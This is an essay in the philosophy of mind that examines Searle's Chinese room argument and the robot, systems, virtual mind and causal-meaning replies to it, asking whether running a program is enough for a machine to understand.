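The claim that the robot understands is about one machine, while strong AI is a claim about everything that could run its program. If the robot runs the supposedly right program and doesn't understand, that one exception refutes strong AI's claim about that program. If the robot does understand, it is only one example in favour of strong AI, and its body, camera or many chips might be part of the reason it understands.

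### Four positions

| Why does the robot understand? | Would anything else that ran its program understand? | Is strong AI true? |
|---|---|---|
| Because of its program alone | Yes | Yes |
| Because its program has the right links to the world | Only if it had similar links | Not in its pure form |
| Because of what its hardware does, apart from running the program | Only if its hardware did the same | No |
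| It doesn't understand | There is no reason to think so | Not for this program |

Defenders of the combination reply conclude that we would have to ascribe intentionality to the robot. If they are right, we can rule out the last row of the table, but the first three remain possible. We can't tell from the reply which of them is correct, because the robot combines the program, the body and the hardware.

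This is a serious limitation, because the defenders offer the reply as a refutation of the Chinese room. The man in the room runs a program but has no camera and no robot body. If the robot understands partly because of its camera and body, Searle can still be right about the room even if he is wrong about the robot, because his claim about the room is false only if the program alone is enough for understanding.

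The second row is the hardest to classify. Searle describes strong AI as the thesis that the right program "with the right inputs and outputs" is sufficient for a mind. Someone who also requires links to the world has given up strong AI if the inputs are only symbols, but has hardly changed it if they include the light that a hamburger reflects into the camera. Searle takes the inputs to be symbols, which is why he thinks the robot reply concedes so much.

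The third row resembles the last of the six replies in Searle's 1980 article, the many mansions reply, which he heard at Berkeley. Its defenders say that if a mind needs special causal processes, engineers will eventually build devices that have them, and those devices will be artificial intelligence. Searle objects only that this redefines strong AI as whatever artificially produces and explains cognition. The original thesis interested him because it was precise enough to test. He is right that the reply doesn't defend strong AI, but it shows that a person could accept his whole argument and still expect engineers to build a machine that understands.

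### The same program in the wrong things

Searle argues that the program can't be what matters by moving it to other things:

1. If the robot understood solely because of its program, anything else that ran the program would understand too.
2. A set of water pipes could run it, and so could a man who speaks only English.
3. Neither the pipes nor the man would understand Chinese.
4. So if the robot understands, it isn't solely because of its program.

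Searle says that even if by some miracle the brains of Chinese speakers ran exactly Schank's program, we could put the same program into English speakers or water pipes, and they still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The first step is correct, because "solely" rules out any other factor. Searle's critics dispute the third step. They mostly agree that the man does not understand Chinese, but say that something else may understand it when he runs the program.

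Even if all the steps are correct, the program may still be part of the explanation. Striking a match explains why it lights, even though it wouldn't light without oxygen. Similarly, the robot's understanding might require both its program and something else. Searle (2002) acknowledges that quite a few people hold this view. They agree that programs aren't enough for a mind but think that mental states are at least computational, perhaps because thinking consists of operations on sentences in a "language of thought" in the brain. The pipes don't count against this view, since its supporters already expect a mind to need more than a program.

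In 1980 Searle gave two further reasons for doubting that a program is related to a computer as a mind is related to a brain. First, we identify a belief by its content, not its form. The belief that it is raining is the same whether someone expresses it in English or in French. Second, the brain produces mental states, but the computer does not produce its program in the same way. The second reason seems weak, because defenders of strong AI compare a mind to the process of running a program rather than to a stored program, and the computer does produce that process.

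### The axioms of 1990

In the 1990 article Searle presents his argument as a derivation from three statements, which he calls axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.

Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and semantics means what the symbols are about. If you type "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, it will type "4", but in Searle's view it has no idea that "4" means 4.

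He concludes that programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them. To see why, suppose that running some program were sufficient for having a mind. By the second axiom, it would also be sufficient for having mental contents. But by the first axiom the program is only syntax, and by the third, syntax isn't sufficient for contents, so no program is sufficient for a mind.

Searle's argument depends mainly on his third axiom, that syntax isn't sufficient for meaning, and this axiom is ambiguous. It may mean that some syntactic processes have no meaning, or that no syntactic process, however complicated, could be sufficient for meaning. Similarly, having a shape isn't sufficient for rolling down a hill, since cubes have shapes and don't roll, but a round shape may be all a stone needs to roll. Searle needs the stronger reading, because on the weaker one the brain-simulating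 robot's program could still be sufficient for meaning.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people usually take the Chinese room to support this axiom. But the room is a single case, and the stronger reading of the axiom covers every possible program. Searle would say that no program would teach the man what the symbols mean. That is plausible about the man, but defenders of the systems reply deny that it is also true of everything his work might produce.

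When the Churchlands accused him of begging the question, Searle answered that the axiom is a logical truth and that trying to imagine it false leads to difficulties. He supposes that Chinese thinking really is going on in the room. The man then gets bored and decides that the symbols stand for chess moves, while someone looking through the window decides that they are stock market predictions. Searle asks which meaning the system is giving off now. He infers that the symbols have no meaning of their own, because we could interpret them in unlimited ways.

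If this argument worked, it would also show that the activity of a human brain has no meaning of its own. A neuroscientist could interpret the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons as a game of chess, but the speaker would still be thinking about hamburgers. So the fact that outsiders can interpret a process in many ways doesn't show that it has no meaning of its own. The argument is also weaker against the robot than against the room. Suppose a certain symbol appears whenever a friend stands in front of the robot's camera, and the symbol causes the robot to say her name. It is then hard to maintain that the symbol stands equally well for a bishop's move.

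Searle adds a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. He also concludes that human brains don't produce minds solely by running a program. In his view, the program doesn't explain understanding in either people or the robot, so he doesn't hold the robot to a stricter standard.

### Persons and their parts

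The philosopher Margaret Boden objected in 1988 that Searle makes a category mistake by treating the brain as the thing that has intelligence instead of as its cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that psychologists who use computational theories don't say that a brain understands English or sees bean sprouts. People do these things, and their brains make it possible. The man inside the robot does the work of its brain, so we shouldn't expect him to understand what people say to it.

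This is a good reason not to infer from the man's ignorance that the robot understands nothing. It fits the combination reply particularly well, because its defenders ask us to consider the robot as a whole. But it shows only who would understand if anyone did. Someone could agree with Boden that whole robots are the right sort of thing to understand English and still think that this one doesn't.

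Searle can also reject the premise, since he holds that mental states are states of the brain.

Boden's second argument, which the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi course notes *Boden's Reply* call the English reply, is about programs. The man in the room has to understand his English rules, or nothing would happen, and Boden thinks a computer has something similar, though much more modest. Its program makes the machine do things, which she says gives the program a "toehold in semantics", where an instruction's meaning lies in what it causes the machine to do. So she rejects Searle's first axiom, that programs are purely formal.

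This toehold is small. An instruction may in this sense mean "add these two numbers", but it isn't about hamburgers, and the robot has to understand remarks about hamburgers. Boden's argument is more useful against the claim that programs have nothing to do with meaning than as an account of how the robot comes to understand.

The philosopher Jack Copeland focuses on the logic of Searle's answer. What is false of a part may be true of the whole. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply* quotes an example from Ned Block. Bill's company may have sold uranium to North Korea even if Bill himself never has. Similarly, a system that includes Bill may understand Chinese even if he knows none.

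Searle thought he had dealt with this by having the man memorise everything, so that the system becomes a part of the man. But then he has to argue from the whole to the part, that because the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system inside him doesn't either. Copeland thinks this is no better. When a cricketer runs to catch a ball, parts of his brain may be solving tensor equations that he has never heard of. Similarly, something in the man's head might understand Chinese although he doesn't. Searle would probably answer that the cricketer's brain only behaves as if it were solving equations. But he would need that further argument, since the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't by itself show that nothing inside him understands it.

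Searle came close to granting the point about wholes when he considered machines that work in parallel, as a brain does. He imagined a Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English. Each man does the job of one node or synapse in a network, and together they give correct answers in Chinese. The Churchlands suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features that none of the men has. Searle replied that this is possible but has nothing to do with computation, because a single man could carry out the same computations one after another, and doing so wouldn't make him understand Chinese.

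In this reply Searle allows that the whole system might understand, but denies that its program would be the reason. But he doesn't show that the man and the gym are computationally the same in every way that matters. One man can get the same results as the gym, but Block's machine that looks up its replies shows that systems with the same results may differ greatly in how they reach them. Someone who thinks the simulated synapses matter because of how they interact won't be persuaded by the fact that a different process could produce the same answers.

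Copeland defends the gym too, and thinks the step from part to whole is an even more glaring fallacy there than in the original room. None of these arguments shows that the whole does understand, and it may lack understanding just as its parts do.

### A virtual mind

Marvin Minsky suggested in 1980 that a running program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man in the room and the whole system, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher the same year. Defenders of this "virtual mind reply" often compare such a mind to a video game character, which is distinct from the console that runs it. One console can run both a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English.

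David Cole gives the fullest defence of this reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks Searle's example seems convincing partly because we hear so little of the conversation. Schank's programs answered a few questions about restaurants, in the third person. A machine that could pass any Turing test would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" Its answers in Chinese wouldn't be about Searle's height or breakfast, and he wouldn't have thought of any of them.

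The robot makes this even clearer, since it and the man inside would give different answers to the question "What do you see?" Cole's argument then goes like this:

1. The robot's answers express certain beliefs, memories and traits of character, if they express any at all.
2. They are not the man's. His own beliefs and memories have no influence on the answers.
3. So if anyone understands the questions, it is somebody other than the man.
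4. The man's failure to understand them therefore doesn't show that nobody does.

Cole argues that this somebody isn't the whole system either. He imagines a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language display a different set of memories and include a denial that the speaker knows the other language. If there are minds behind the answers, there are two, because one mind can't both know Korean and not know it. Two minds can't both be identical with one system, and Cole sees no reason to identify the system with one rather than the other. He concludes that minds are more abstract than the machines that produce them.

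The different answers show that any mind that understands them isn't the man's, but they don't show that such a mind exists. Conan Doyle created no extra minds by writing about Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson, even though the two characters have different memories and abilities and neither is identical with him.

How much this matters depends on who has the burden of proof. Searle claims that running the program produces no understanding, so he has to rule out a second mind, and the man's ignorance doesn't rule one out. The philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote in 1989 that Searle had not answered this adequately. Searle comes closest to answering it when he complains that our only grounds for believing in a second mind are the program and the behaviour. But defenders of the combination reply claim that the robot does understand, so they have to give grounds for that claim, and Cole's conditional isn't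 enough.

Other critics have found the virtual mind unbelievable. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagines the room enlarged to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. He thinks it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could be associated with their work without affecting their consciousness. But it is not clear why it should, since we don't expect a person's nerve cells to be aware of what the person understands.

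Of all the replies, the virtual mind reply remains closest to strong AI. Its defenders say that the character and abilities of the new mind depend entirely on the program and its data. But they have to change Searle's wording. He described strong AI as the claim that the appropriately programmed computer "really is a mind". Taken literally, this would imply that some minds weigh six pounds and have stereo speakers, and we could reject it without the Chinese room argument. The virtual mind reply defends the version worth discussing, which is that running the program creates a mind.

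### Meaning from outside

Georges Rey combined the systems reply with the robot reply in *What's really going on in Searle's "Chinese room"* (1986). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed that passing the Turing test isn't enough for understanding. He also pointed out that the room functions nothing like a real Chinese speaker, because a Chinese speaker sees things and acts on them. He therefore argued that we should ask whether the whole system understands, and put that system in a robot that can also see and act.

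In 2002 Rey wrote that such a system would need what he called "a modest mind". It would perceive, reason deductively and inductively, and make decisions based on its goals and its picture of the world. It would understand a sentence by translating it into its own internal representations. Rey thinks we would have to explain its behaviour in the same way as a Chinese speaker's. He accuses Searle of treating functionalists like behaviourists, as though they didn't care what happens between the question and the answer.

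Rey also has a good reply to the first axiom. A program specifies its operations without mentioning what the symbols mean, but it doesn't follow that they mean nothing. A librarian can order books by the numbers on their spines without reading them, and the books still have contents. The robot's program may likewise process symbols by their shapes even though each symbol is about something, but what gives the symbols their meaning is a separate question.

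Rey and several other philosophers appeal to causal connections. On this kind of theory, a system has a concept of a kiwi if it uses one of its states to represent the presence of kiwis and that state has the right causal connection to them. It doesn't matter whether the system is a brain, a computer or a hydraulic machine.

If this is correct, the robot can understand, but its program doesn't fully explain why. The same program's symbols would mean something else if it were connected to a different world, and nothing if it were connected to no world at all. Tim Crane, a British philosopher, accepts this consequence. He thinks the room alone can't understand Chinese, but that its symbols might begin to have meaning if the outside world could affect it. He adds that this amounts to conceding that thinking isn't simply the manipulation of symbols. A successful robot reply would therefore refute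 Searle's claim that the robot doesn't understand, but would confirm his claim that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

Searle doesn't accept even this much, because he thinks a camera only supplies more symbols. Fodor answered that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between its symbols and the world. He also complained that Searle offers no alternative explanation for the considerable evidence that mental processes involve manipulating symbols. If Fodor is right, the program is at least part of why the robot understands.

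Fodor later changed his mind about what was wrong with the example and argued in a 1991 reply that the man isn't running the program at all. In a real machine each symbol directly causes the next step, whereas in the room a person has to read the symbol and decide to obey the rule. We therefore can't learn anything from the room about a machine that really does what a Chinese speaker's brain does.

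Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms of his argument. He took Fodor to be saying that the man doesn't carry out the steps of the program precisely because he sets out to. I think Searle has the stronger argument. Turing explained what a computer is by describing a clerk who follows rules, and it would be strange if the clerk turned out not to be computing. Haugeland's demon, who stimulates the neurons of a Chinese speaker, also seems to be a problem for Fodor. By his later standard, her brain stops running its program when the demon intervenes, although she goes on talking exactly as before.

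Fodor's revision, if it worked, would still help the defenders of the combination reply. Their robot has a computer in its skull instead of a man, so nothing Searle says about the man would apply to it.

Fred Dretske, another philosopher who explained meaning by causal connections, thought the connections also needed the right history. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add. He compared the states of most machines to counterfeit money, which can be perfect in every detail but comes from the wrong place. By his standard, a robot that left the factory this morning with a copy of somebody's brain would have no beliefs yet, however well it talked. It might acquire some by learning. An identical robot with the same program and ten years' experience could then understand what the new one doesn't, so again the program wouldn't fully explain why a robot understands.

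### Recipes and cakes

Another group of critics object that Searle confuses a program with the running of a program. Dennett remarks that a program lying on a shelf can't cause anything, not even an addition. A computer that runs the program is a physical machine, in which voltages cause other voltages. David Chalmers makes the point with a parody of Searle's axioms:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness.
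3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore, following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake.

The conclusion is false although the premises seem true. Following a recipe can produce something crumbly even though the recipe itself isn't crumbly. Similarly, a machine may have mental contents even though the program it runs is purely formal. Searle's axioms are about programs, so he needs a further premise to reach a conclusion about running them.

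The parody exposes the gap, but cakes are a poor comparison for defenders of strong AI to use. A recipe specifies ingredients, such as flour and butter. If the instructions were only to mix the first thing with the second and heat the result, someone could follow them with sand and glue. Programs are like this second sort of recipe because they don't specify ingredients, which is Searle's objection to them.

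In 1990, Searle had considered whether a running computer could give off consciousness as a physical effect, just as his own gave off heat, a hum and sometimes crunching sounds. He thought this was scientifically out of the question but admitted that the Chinese room doesn't refute it. He also thought the idea was no use to strong AI. A program considered abstractly has no physical powers, he argued, and if we consider the machine instead, then its material matters, which contradicts the basic premise of strong AI.

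Searle's dilemma leaves out the possibility that Chalmers and other functionalists care about most. When two machines made of different materials run the same program, their parts affect one another in the same pattern. This pattern is physical, since it consists of causes and effects, but it can occur in both silicon and water pipes. If it produces understanding, the program explains the robot's understanding by specifying the pattern. Searle needs to show that the pattern isn't enough for understanding, and his dilemma doesn't do this.

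Searle also said strong AI is a form of dualism, because its supporters believe the mind has no essential connection with the brain. But something can be physical without depending on one particular material. A debt can exist on paper, on a computer or in two people's memories, and we can explain it without an immaterial substance.

In the 1990s Searle made a more radical argument, that whether something runs a program depends on how we interpret it. He claimed that the molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. If he is right, the robot runs its program only in the sense that someone interprets it that way, and a fact about the interpreter can hardly explain why the robot understands.

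Critics such as Block and Haugeland replied that running a program requires more than a matching pattern. A computer running WordStar would have put a different letter on the screen if you had pressed a different key, and nothing similar is true of the wall. I think this answer is sufficient. It also makes Searle's earlier objections more important, because the robot does run its program and he has to explain why that isn't enough.

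### Must a program understand, or could one?

In 2002, Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt replied to Searle, who had criticized Simon's claims about computers in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they divide strong AI into two theses. Logical strong AI is the claim that any program that passes the Turing test necessarily understands. Empirical strong AI is the claim that it is possible to program a computer that convincingly satisfies the ordinary criteria of understanding. They think Searle has refuted the first thesis but that his argument does not affect the second.

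The claim Searle attacks lies between the two. He takes strong AI to say that there is some right program and that anything running it must have a mind, not that every program with the right behaviour produces one. Someone could reject logical strong AI because of Block's lookup table and still believe that a simulation of every synapse would be such a program. If the Chinese room argument works, it counts against this claim too, since the man can run any program and understand nothing.

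It doesn't count against the claim that some computer with some program could understand. That computer's understanding might depend partly on its sensors, its history or its material, and one example of a man who understands nothing can't show that all these additions would fail. Simon and Eisenstadt themselves seem to rely on such an addition when they say that computers understand words by connecting them with the things they stand for, "as detected through sensory stimuli". This puts them in the second row of the table, with Rey.

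Simon and Eisenstadt discuss three actual programs and conclude that the evidence for empirical strong AI is overwhelming. They think it is easier to establish that a machine understands than that a person does, because we can see exactly how the machine works. Searle thinks that seeing how the machine works removes our reason for crediting it with understanding. Simon and Eisenstadt look inside the machine for a procedure that determines which things a word applies to, and they regard the question as settled when they find it, but Searle would say that the procedure is more symbol manipulation.

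Their definition of the empirical thesis makes it too easy to defend. If the ordinary criteria of understanding concern only what a machine says and does, Searle can agree that a computer could satisfy them, because he stipulated that the man in the room gives perfect answers. The thesis conflicts with his view only if satisfying the criteria means that the machine really understands. Even then, it conflicts with his opinion of what computers are likely to do, not with his argument, since he says he hasn't tried to prove that a computer can't think.
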